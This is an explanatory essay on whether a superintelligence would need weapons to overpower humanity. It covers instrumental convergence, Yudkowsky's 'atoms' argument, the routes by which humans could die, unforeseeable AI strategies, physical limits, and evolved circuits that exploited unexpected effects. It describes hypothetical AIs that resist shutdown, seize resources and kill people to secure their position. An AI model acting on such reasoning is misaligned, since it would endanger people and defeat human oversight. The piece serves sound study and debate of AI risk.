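# Whether a superintelligence would need weapons, and what unknown technologies could mean for humanity

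## The question and the ideas behind it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that an artificial superintelligence whose goals differed from people's could take control of the world, and that everyone might die. Some of them add that it would do this with technologies no human has yet thought of, and that it might even use the matter in human bodies. Critics answer that inventions need laboratories and factories, that violence uses up resources and can fail, and that human bodies make very poor raw material.

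The question is whether a superintelligence would need weapons to defeat humanity, and what would happen to people if it did not. This combines three questions, and people often argue about one while thinking they are arguing about another. The first is about capability, whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity at all. The second is about means, whether it would need weapons to do so. The third is about motive, whether it would gain anything by killing people.

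These questions can have different answers. An AI might be able to win but have nothing to gain from anyone's death. It might win without weapons and then kill everyone through what it built afterwards. Or it might have strong reasons to want humans out of the way but lack the power to remove them. So an argument that human bodies are poor raw material bears on an AI's motive but not its capability, and a proof that an AI could seize every computer on Earth would not settle whether anybody dies.

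The best-known book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, separates motive from capability. Its fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, covers why an AI would wipe people out when it could leave them alone, and its sixth, *We'd Lose*, covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight. Public debate is less precise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They also distinguish two dangers that are easy to confuse: a person who misuses AI, for instance to make a weapon, and an AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. The question of whether weapons are needed arises only for the second danger, because a person who misuses AI to make a weapon has already set out to get one.

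### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early and still useful definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to dealing with people and showing good sense. He left open what it runs on and whether it has experiences. Although companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, he excluded them because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

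Bostrom's definition covers thinking, not factories or armies. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with Yudkowsky's views, defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". That definition more or less settles the capability question, since something with far greater military capacity than humanity can presumably beat humanity. Bostrom's definition is the better one to use here because it leaves open how far superior thinking would translate into the power to act, and a good part of the disagreement is about that.

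AI systems could also be dangerous even if they fell well short of either definition. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together. His argument depends on the number of AIs and doesn't require unknown technology.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Such an AI could still be fond of people. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, and a hostile one counts human deaths as a gain. Most of the arguments concern indifferent AIs.

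Takeover means that AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes, whether or not people die. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, excludes cases where the AIs acquire that power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Disempowerment is the effect of a takeover on people, who lose the deciding say over their future but may go on living. Both terms are narrower than "loss of control", a phrase common in policy documents. The International AI Safety Report uses it for AI systems that operate outside of anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A program that copies itself onto rented servers and evades its owners would fit that description, even if it had not taken over.

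Extinction means the death of every human. For his estimates, Greenblatt defines it as everyone being dead within 300 years of an AI takeover, and because of it. He also counts a person as dead if an AI forcibly rewrites their mind into a very different one. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the figures are one informed person's judgement. But if he is roughly right, most takeovers would leave some people alive and powerless. MIRI's research leadership is far more pessimistic, and puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The two figures measure different things, because Greenblatt assumes a takeover has happened and MIRI's figure includes the chance that one happens.

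### What counts as a weapon

"Weapon" here means something made or used to harm people. This includes a missile that is never launched and a kitchen knife used in a murder. An AI that won by threatening to launch missiles would also have relied on weapons, even if nobody died.

Two things can look like weapons but don't count as weapons here. One is a tool that gives control without harm, such as an administrator's password, a controlling share in a company or a persuasive argument. The other is an activity that kills as a side effect. If an AI covered the continents with power plants and the waste heat made the planet unlivable, it would have killed everyone with equipment built to generate electricity.

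Under this definition, the claim that a superintelligence would need no weapons is compatible with everyone dying, so it is less comforting than it sounds. Some technologies are borderline cases, such as machines that take matter apart and build other things from it. An AI that uses them on soldiers to end their resistance is using a weapon, while an AI that uses them to collect carbon from the landscape is mining. The distinction matters because predicting the first use requires showing that the AI would have opponents worth fighting, while predicting the second requires showing that the landscape contains something worth extracting.

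### Why almost any goal favours resources and survival

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) starts from the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. He then argues that very different final goals share some intermediate ones, a thesis he calls instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal concerns the future can act on it only while it is running, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to acquire matter, energy and computing time, because with good enough technology it can turn them into nearly anything its goal calls for. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an AI uses. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources on recounting them, becoming slightly more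 certain each time, as long as this has no drawback and it has no better use for the resources. People can also be obstacles to an AI's goal. In MIRI's example, an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill, and a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

This gives the AI a reason, but Bostrom grants that other reasons can outweigh it. An agent with no easy way to expand may find that gathering more resources is not worth the effort, and an agent that suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic complications that he says nobody yet fully understands. He adds that one can predict an agent's intermediate goals without being able to predict its particular actions.

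The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow attacks the thesis more directly in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds some biases toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's existing desires, or keep more options open later. He does not find better than even odds that such an agent would promote its own survival or acquire resources. One can reply that Bostrom's thesis is about getting into a better position for later action, and that a model in which the agent chooses only once cannot represent this. The bias toward open options also looks like a good part of what Bostrom needed, since money and energy are useful mainly because they keep options open. Still, Gallow's result weakens the step from "resources are useful for most goals" to "the AI will very probably take them".

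*The problem* (2025), the version of MIRI's essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that not knowing what a superintelligence would do is no reason for optimism, because most of the states of the world it might aim for have no living humans in them. That is plausible for the set of all possible goals, but AI companies do not draw goals at random from that set. How optimistic to be therefore depends on how well training works, which the argument from instrumental goals cannot settle.

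### The sentence about atoms

One sentence by Yudkowsky has influenced this debate more than any formal argument. He wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it could find another use for the atoms in your body.

The sentence first appeared in print in Yudkowsky (2008), the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had shown drafts to colleagues well before that. A mailing-list reply of 5 June 2006 quotes his announcement of the chapter, then titled *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. The draft behind MIRI's Korean translation, dated 31 August 2006, has the final title, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Some citations therefore give 2006 and others 2008.

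Retellings of the sentence about atoms mostly leave out its context. Just before that sentence, Yudkowsky described an AI that acquires what he calls rapid infrastructure, meaning some way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. His main example was molecular manufacturing, which builds objects by placing atoms or small molecules in chosen positions. An AI with that power, he wrote, need not bother with "marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and people would survive only if the AI specifically took account of how this would affect them.

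Yudkowsky was attacking the assumption that a machine must hate people to kill them. He argued that, given enough power, indifference is sufficient. The sentence is about motive. He takes capability for granted because the preceding paragraphs had already given the AI its infrastructure, and he doesn't estimate how valuable human bodies would be to it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues make the
 same point in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", where they attribute the danger to competing uses for scarce resources rather than to robot resentment.

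A later version of the argument is easier to attack. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes it in his point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky. In it, an AI bent on making paperclips does not hate you, but it could make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost". An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up, and that value can be large or small. A reader may therefore fairly ask how many paperclips the AI could make from your atoms, and whether they would be worth the effort.

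### Three ways people could die

In a short post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, argues that an AI with no feelings about humanity would destroy it. He quotes the sentence about atoms and then gives several reasons, only one of which has much to do with atoms. Living things contain energy that the AI could burn. If it encloses the Sun to collect the light, the Earth freezes. And people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real rival. Soares concludes that, together, these reasons make the outcome overdetermined. They are better considered separately, because each depends on different facts and a reply to one can leave the others unanswered.

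An AI could kill people in order to win, either because they might stop it or because its position would be safer afterwards with fewer humans alive. This is the route that involves weapons, and it matters most when the AI is not very strong. Redwood Research notes that a less powerful AI would be less sure of succeeding without killing people, though it might also want to keep human allies for a time. A much stronger AI could take other precautions. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever, but a commenter under his post replies that several AI guards for every human would use almost none of such an AI's resources.

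An AI could also kill people to use the matter or energy in their bodies or in the living world around them. This is the literal meaning of Yudkowsky's sentence. Soares observes that a completely indifferent AI could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, so its decision to harvest the biosphere would depend on whether doing so yields more energy than it uses, not on whether the Sun holds more.

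People could also die as a by-product of what the AI builds. In this case the AI neither fights people nor wants anything they are made of, but its mines, factories and power plants take away the air, water or sunlight they need. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The example of Earth freezing after an AI encloses the Sun belongs here, because Earth would freeze whether or not the AI had any use for human bodies.

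Greenblatt sorts the deaths a little differently. He puts raw material and by-products together under industrial expansion and adds a category for AIs that actively want people dead, perhaps because humans figured so heavily in their training. He thinks this last category contributes little, around a 4% chance of extinction. Only an indifferent AI's motive needs further explanation, and more than one route can apply to it at once. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

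Writers who accept all three routes still disagree about which matters most. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length under the post, thought a wholly indifferent AI might kill people for resources, but he considered two other causes more likely. One is a war between powerful AI systems in which humans are in the way, and the other is a weak AI that kills many people because it has no other way to be sure they won't threaten it.

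## Why a superintelligence might use means humans would not recognise

All of these routes to human deaths presuppose an AI with the power to take them. People who think a superintelligence would have that power often decline to say how it would get it, on the grounds that a much better mind would find methods nobody today could name. Critics hear an excuse in this. There is a real argument behind it, though, and it is easier to judge with its steps laid out:

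1. In a conflict with people, a superintelligence would pick whichever of its available means best served its goals.
2. Some workable means depend on facts that people do not know, so people would not expect the plan to succeed even if they saw all of it.
3. A superintelligence would discover some of those facts and be able to act on them.
4. Some of the plans it could then make would serve it better than the threats people already know about, such as missiles and computer viruses.
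5. It would therefore probably use means that people would not recognise in advance.

If the argument works, a superintelligence might need none of the weapons that people now guard against, and a defence that starts from a list of known threats would have gaps. The argument doesn't show that the AI would win, or that it would do without weapons, since a device nobody has thought of is still a weapon if its purpose is to kill people.

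### Predicting the winner but not the move

The argument usually starts with chess. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, but they could not predict its exact moves. Anyone who could do that could have played as well as Deep Blue. As a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more confident that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor once told him that nobody could write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital is an archived reference site on AI alignment, and Yudkowsky wrote much of it.

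That sounds paradoxical, because the result of a game depends only on the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for each legal move. If you have no idea and there are 20 legal moves, you can give each of them 5%. Another player, RandomBlue, then chooses its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

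A surprising move from RandomBlue is also probably a bad one, which improves your chances, whereas a surprising move from Deep Blue reduces them. Deep Blue plays a move only if it expects to do better after that move than after any other legal move, so a move you had dismissed is probably better than the one you thought best. You can hold both sets of beliefs only because you can't calculate the whole game. With unlimited computing power, you would know what followed from each move, and the gap between those beliefs would disappear.

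Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, however, that an AI could be unpredictable simply because it looks for solutions where people don't, and still perform worse than they do. We assume Deep Blue's odd moves are good because we already have reason to think it plays well.

Chess is also too weak an example for the argument. A spectator who doubts a move can play through the continuation and see the checkmate, knowing only the rules. The argument's premise is more extreme because it involves facts that humans don't know.

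### The air conditioner

An agent has what Arbital calls strong cognitive uncontainability (strong uncontainability for short) if it knows facts that we lack and can use them to make plans we would not recognise as workable even if someone showed them to us. "Uncontainable" here refers to what our minds can hold, not to whether locks or firewalls can confine the agent.

Suppose you ask someone from the 10th century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. They would understand the problem and could suggest building somewhere cooler, or leading a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, and showing them the blueprint wouldn't help much. The air conditioner has a sealed loop of pipe containing a fluid, with a pump, an outdoor coil, a narrow valve and an indoor coil. The pump compresses the fluid while it is a gas, making it hotter than the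 outdoor air, so it gives off heat in the outdoor coil and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through the valve to lower pressure, where it evaporates and becomes colder than the room. It takes up heat from the house in the indoor coil and returns to the pump as a gas.

Someone who doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature sees a machine that pushes something round in circles. If they could touch the outdoor coil, they might well conclude that it was a heater. They would also have to learn that electricity can drive the pump. But a bright person could pick all this up in a few lessons, and would then see why the design works. A handful of missing facts had kept them from recognising a good plan, and thinking harder about the blueprint would not have supplied those facts. (Getting from a blueprint to a machine that runs is a further problem, which the example leaves out.)

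Whether an agent is strongly uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. Tic-tac-toe is the boundary case. People can play it perfectly, so no opponent, however intelligent, can do better than draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The game has no undiscovered facts for the opponent to use. Arbital adds that the computer playing the game sits in the real world. Unlike the game, its surroundings are too complex to hold in one's head. If the program could switch its transistors in a pattern that turned them into a radio transmitter, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

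### Helicopters and starships

A chimpanzee that has climbed a tree might feel safe from people because it can't foresee ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander uses this comparison to ask what a superintelligence could do that would be as unimaginable to us as a helicopter is to a chimpanzee. He also gives a good argument for the sceptics, which is that people already tell stories about starships they can't build, so a starship from a superior mind would impress us without baffling us. On this view, the step from chimpanzee to human may have happened only once, and nothing remains that we couldn't at least imagine.

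Alexander looked for evidence in GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. OpenAI's model o3 had a reputation for guesses that looked impossible. He gave it a Street View image of a bare plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, then several of his own unpublished photographs, mirrored and with the metadata removed. o3 named the right region for the plain, and its guess at the exact spot was about 110 miles off. It correctly placed a picture of rocks and an imaginary country's flag just north of Gorak Shep in Nepal. But it placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest and mistook a brown patch of the Mekong for the Ganges.

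He came away slightly reassured, because o3 seemed to use cues that people understand, such as vegetation and the colour of the sky, and it failed when a picture contained too little information. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reports that readers' own trials had mixed results. Humans can seem just as uncanny. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes a GeoGuessr expert, Trevor Rainbolt, who saw a photograph of nothing but blue sky and correctly said it was taken in Indonesia. o3 is now an old model, and one guessing game can't settle what a superintelligence could do. Still, this feat seemed like magic only until someone listed the clues, which made it recognisable as skill.

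The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, is much less confident in human imagination. A single-celled paramecium has no concept of a question, and Wolpert asks whether there are concepts just as basic that human brains cannot form. He notes that every mathematical proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, as is human speech. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a tool that evolved for everyday conversation were exactly what is needed to describe the universe. Mathematics may seem sufficient to us only because we cannot notice what it leaves out.

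Wolpert adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality in full. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have gone one way, the probability that the next one does too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is almost 1 when n is in the billions. But the rule treats humans as another case of the same kind, and humans differ from other species in the relevant respect because they have produced science. The point about language is harder to dismiss. Wolpert grants that our science may be on its way to a complete account of everything our experiments can reach, and the disagreement is over how much lies beyond that.

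The argument about unrecognised means does not depend on Wolpert's conclusion. The person with the blueprint was able to grasp every idea in it, but missing a few facts is enough to keep someone from recognising a means. If Wolpert is right, matters are worse, because a superintelligence might also have plans that no one could ever explain to us, just as no one can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

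### Four meanings of "unknown"

The air conditioner has a weakness as an analogy. What the 10th century lacked was partly physics, namely a correct account of heat and gases. Physicists now have laws that describe ordinary matter very accurately, so a critic can say that surprises of that size are over. How good this reply is depends on what "unknown" means, and people use the word for at least four things:

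- Unknown physics consists of laws or effects that present theory does not contain. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy appeals to it in an interview summarised by shanzson, in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*. Your dog, he says, might guess that you would kill it by biting, and what an AI "capable of doing novel physics research" could come up with is likewise beyond him.
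- Unknown technology is a device or method that nobody has conceived but that works under the laws we have. A past example comes from the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, lay hidden in existing ideas about computation until someone noticed it.
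- Unknown facts about complex systems, such as cells or minds, can remain even when the underlying laws are complete. Nielsen points out that a perfect theory of physics and infinite computing power would not tell you that human bodies use DNA and ribosomes, because evolution could have gone differently. Somebody has to look.
- Unexpected uses of familiar tools require no new device at all. A burglar who knows that a common lock opens when you tap it in the right place has a plan that would seem hopeless to the owner.

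Any of the other three could supply a plan that we would fail to recognise, so the argument does not need unknown physics. Knowing all the laws of physics would not protect us, because we can know the rules of a system without knowing what follows from them. Water obeys quantum mechanics, but Nielsen wrote that, as of 2023, physicists had not managed to derive the standard equations of fluid flow from it. He expects that our existing theories contain many phenomena nobody has noticed, and that a superintelligence would find a good number of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also stay within known physics when they imagine an AI's mature technology. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the particular devices are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict they would run close to the physical limits.

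The argument is more plausible if it doesn't rely on unknown physics, but the AI then has more work to do. Facts about cells come from observation, and devices have to be built. The argument's third step is that the AI would discover the facts and be able to act on them. Doing so would take time and equipment, and how much of each is a separate dispute.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that fast reactions, perfect memory and superior planning are enough to make an AI dangerous without exotic technology, and that the case for worrying about AI should start with these abilities because more people will accept it. If that is right, unrecognisable means would affect people's ability to prepare more than a superintelligence's ability to win.

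### Where surprises are likely

A superintelligence is more likely to find surprising methods in domains that are rich and only partly explored. Human psychology is the standard example. It is very complicated, much of it is poorly understood, and the tricks people have already found for influencing one another often surprised those who first came across them. More such tricks probably remain to be found. There is less room for surprise in a well-understood machine with few moving parts, and almost none in tic-tac-toe.

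History also suggests that a superintelligence might use means we would not recognise. People in the 20th century had options that people in the 10th could not have recognised, although their brains were the same. A superintelligence would differ from us more in ability, so it should have even more such options. Most generations that thought they knew the basic laws of the universe were wrong, so it would be a little suspicious if ours were the first to be right.

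The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Those ten centuries contained an enormous amount of trial and error by millions of people, so the comparison shows what accumulated knowledge can do, but not how quickly a better mind could accumulate it. Later corrections to a theory also tend to be smaller than earlier ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, gives the shape of the Earth as an example. Greek philosophers of the 5th century BCE thought it was a sphere, Newton corrected this to a slightly flattened sphere, and nobody expects another correction to change the shape radically.

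We understand chemistry well enough to rule some things out. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but do not change their nuclei, which determine whether an atom is lead or gold. So we can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. We are confident because we know why it can't be done, as well as because many attempts have failed.

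A weaker limit comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many stars. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had been before, and advanced minds could discover how to do it, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. This is some evidence against the most spectacular kinds of unknown physics. It is very little help in judging what a machine could do on one planet, because nobody would notice that from another star.

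### What physics forbids at any level of intelligence

A superintelligence could not make 2 + 2 equal 5. It also could not write a program that decides, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, because Alan Turing proved that no such program exists. It probably could not find quick, exact methods for solving the large family of puzzles that computer scientists call NP-complete, though nobody has proved that such methods don't exist. Known physics also rules out sending a signal faster than light.

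Energy is the limit that matters most in practice. An AI cannot create energy, so it has to collect it from sources such as sunlight, fuels or the Earth's heat. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of the heat it takes in into work, where Th and Tc are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the maximum is 50%, however skilled the engineer. The Effective Altruism Forum post concludes that a superintelligence's energy industry would look familiar, with collectors, transmission lines and a branching network, even if it worked better than ours.

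That seems right for energy on a large scale. It is less reassuring about everything else, because a conservation law limits totals but doesn't rule out particular devices. A modern air conditioner, for example, moves about three joules of heat out of a house for each joule of electricity it uses. This breaks no conservation law, because the air conditioner moves that heat rather than creating it. Great harm also doesn't always require a great store of energy. Nielsen's example is the bacteria that used ordinary sunlight to begin releasing oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, and very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

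Chaos limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so any measurement eventually becomes useless for predicting what happens next. A post from AI Impacts works this out for pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about 5. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million. An error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, would by then be about 2.4 centimetres, as large as a disk. Measuring the position five times more precisely would extend the prediction by one bounce.

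*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the weather, where detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days, and suggests it may also apply to people. Single neurons can behave chaotically. It is still unclear whether whole brains do too, but if they do, even a superintelligence could not reliably predict how someone would respond to everything it said, which would make precise long-term manipulation harder.

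A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, replies that intelligence is mostly about steering. A good pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it rather than forecasting twelve bounces, and people cope with the weather by building roofs. This is a good reply, but it implies that the agent must keep watching and correcting, so it can't think of a perfect plan at the start and let it run. Each correction gives somebody a chance to notice.

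### A threat that nobody can describe

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits any observation. They mainly target the claim about AI motives. If an AI's friendly behaviour is no evidence that it is friendly, they say, one might as well suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. The complaint applies at least as well to claims about unknown means. A believer can answer any obstacle a critic names by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it, and no experiment could prove this answer wrong.

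Nielsen explains why believers would lack a detailed account of the method even if they were right. If people can describe a path to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing description would also be dangerous to publish, since somebody could follow it. We should therefore expect to see no detailed account whether the danger is real or imaginary, so its absence should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. Nielsen adds that this makes good arguments against the risk as hard to construct as good arguments for it.

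A claim can be open to evidence even if no single observation would refute it, as a commenter points out in *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion. Evidence on strong uncontainability could come from showing experts a set of designs by an AI, some of which work and some of which don't, and asking them which are which before anyone builds them. If the experts continue to do well as AI systems get stronger, that counts against the idea. If they begin to reject designs that turn out to work, that counts in its favour. Computer searches have already found some solutions that nobody had foreseen, but a solution can be unforeseen and still be recognisable.

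Wolpert considers a similar complaint, that talk of things we can't conceive is no better than talk of ghosts. He replies that such things could still affect what we observe, for instance if events that look random to us would be predictable to a better mind. He also suggests that we may one day be able to ask our more intelligent successors, possibly AIs. He expects these successors within 50 to 100 years, but we couldn't get their answer until they existed.

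So the objection does not refute the cautious claim that there may be workable means we would not recognise, but it does count against the common use of that claim to answer every practical difficulty. If someone argues that an AI would need years to build factories, the reply that "it would think of something" is only as good as the reasons for believing that manufacturing has large unexplored shortcuts. Those reasons might exist, but they have to come from facts about manufacturing. An article in Lawfare fairly lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, and perhaps cannot.

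### From the chessboard to the world

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Neither is true of the world, so one can object that we can learn nothing about it from chess engines.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess engine Stockfish 17 to explain part of why a superintelligence might use means humans would not recognise. Knowing the rules of chess does not help you foresee Stockfish's moves, because the rules have far more consequences than any mind can survey. A better player knows more of those consequences. The world has looser rules than chess and, unlike chess, hidden information, so it should leave even more room for surprise.

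The evidence from games is more mixed than this suggests. The Effective Altruism Forum post looks at AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained from scratch in 2017, in less than a day, to play chess far better than any human. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and it found no secret way to win quickly. Experts can follow most of its moves, and many of the baffling ones make sense after they have tried a few continuations. A comment under the post replies that Go looks different, and that richer games leave more room for surprise. Perfect play contains no surprises in tic-tac-toe, some in chess and more in Go. Real life is much richer than Go, so on this view the chess result understates how surprising a superintelligence's methods would be.

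That is a fair defence of the claim that we couldn't predict the AI's moves. But the chess argument also claims that we can still predict who wins, and that claim is weaker outside chess. We expect Stockfish to beat us because engines have beaten people thousands of times, from equal starting positions, in a game where nobody can add pieces or refuse to play. A superintelligence would have no such record against humanity. It might also start from a much worse position, without hands, factories or legal standing, and watched by people who could switch it off.

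The forum post uses chess ratings to estimate how much the starting position matters. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about 10 to 1. AlphaZero's rating is around 3,500 and a grandmaster's around 2,500, which makes AlphaZero the favourite by roughly 300 to 1. One estimate puts the value of a pawn at about 200 points. A queen is worth nine or ten pawns, so without its queen AlphaZero would drop to something like 1,500, and the grandmaster would be the favourite by about the same margin. The calculation assumes that each pawn's worth of missing material lowers the rating by the same amount, which is doubtful for a loss that large, and nobody knows how big a disadvantage an AI would start with against humanity. But a worse starting position does reduce the stronger player's advantage. Hidden information also works against both sides. An AI that has to guess what people know and how they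 will react can make mistakes that Stockfish can't, because Stockfish sees the whole board.

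## Cases where a search or a rival used effects nobody expected

Chess is a weaker test than a case where something worked because of facts that informed people had missed. Several such cases exist, most of them from computer programs that search huge numbers of designs. The best-known historical comparison is the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru.

### A circuit with unconnected parts

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, had a program design an electronic circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided only 100 cells in the corner of a chip that software can rewire. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle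 of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times longer, a full millisecond, so many people thought the task was impossible.

The program was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a way to wire the cells. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones from the better scorers, with a few random changes in each. At five seconds per trial, a generation took about four minutes, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts for both tones. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared.

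To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether it still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these unconnected cells badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell received its output. Fixing others only added stray pulses or a short delay, so popular accounts in which the circuit stops working without them are a little exaggerated. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

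The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but it made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. After another 100 generations of evolution, it performed perfectly again.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to strong uncontainability. An engineer could not have seen from the wiring diagram why the circuit would work, because the diagram left out an effect the circuit depended on. But the program had no model of the effect either. It ran about 250,000 trials on a physical chip and kept the designs that scored well. The search also needed human help, since Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score gave no credit for small improvements. So the experiment supports the claim that workable designs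 can depend on facts nobody has noticed, but it doesn't show that a mind could find such designs by thinking.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

A later experiment tried to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Oscillators usually keep time with a capacitor, but this experiment didn't use one. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that 10 of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target.

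Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Layzell had found that oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so to get the search started he had also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the copper tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to pass.

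Other circuits depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, because current leaked away through it. Swapping the transistors in a working oscillator for nominally identical ones could change its frequency by as much as 30%.

The evolved radio shows that a list of the ways a device can interact with its surroundings may be incomplete, even for a device with ten transistors. It is not a small version of an AI breaking out of isolation, as Arbital's tic-tac-toe program might do by turning its transistors into a transmitter. The evolved circuit only received signals, and it made no use of any information in them. The surprise is also not a sign of superior ability, and according to Arbital, neither are most anecdotes of this kind.

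Bird and Layzell also conclude that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which influences to include, and nobody would have included the computers across the room. They also describe a simulation of the evolved oscillators that included all the stray capacitance the physical circuit should have had, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate.

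### Detectors designed in a simulator

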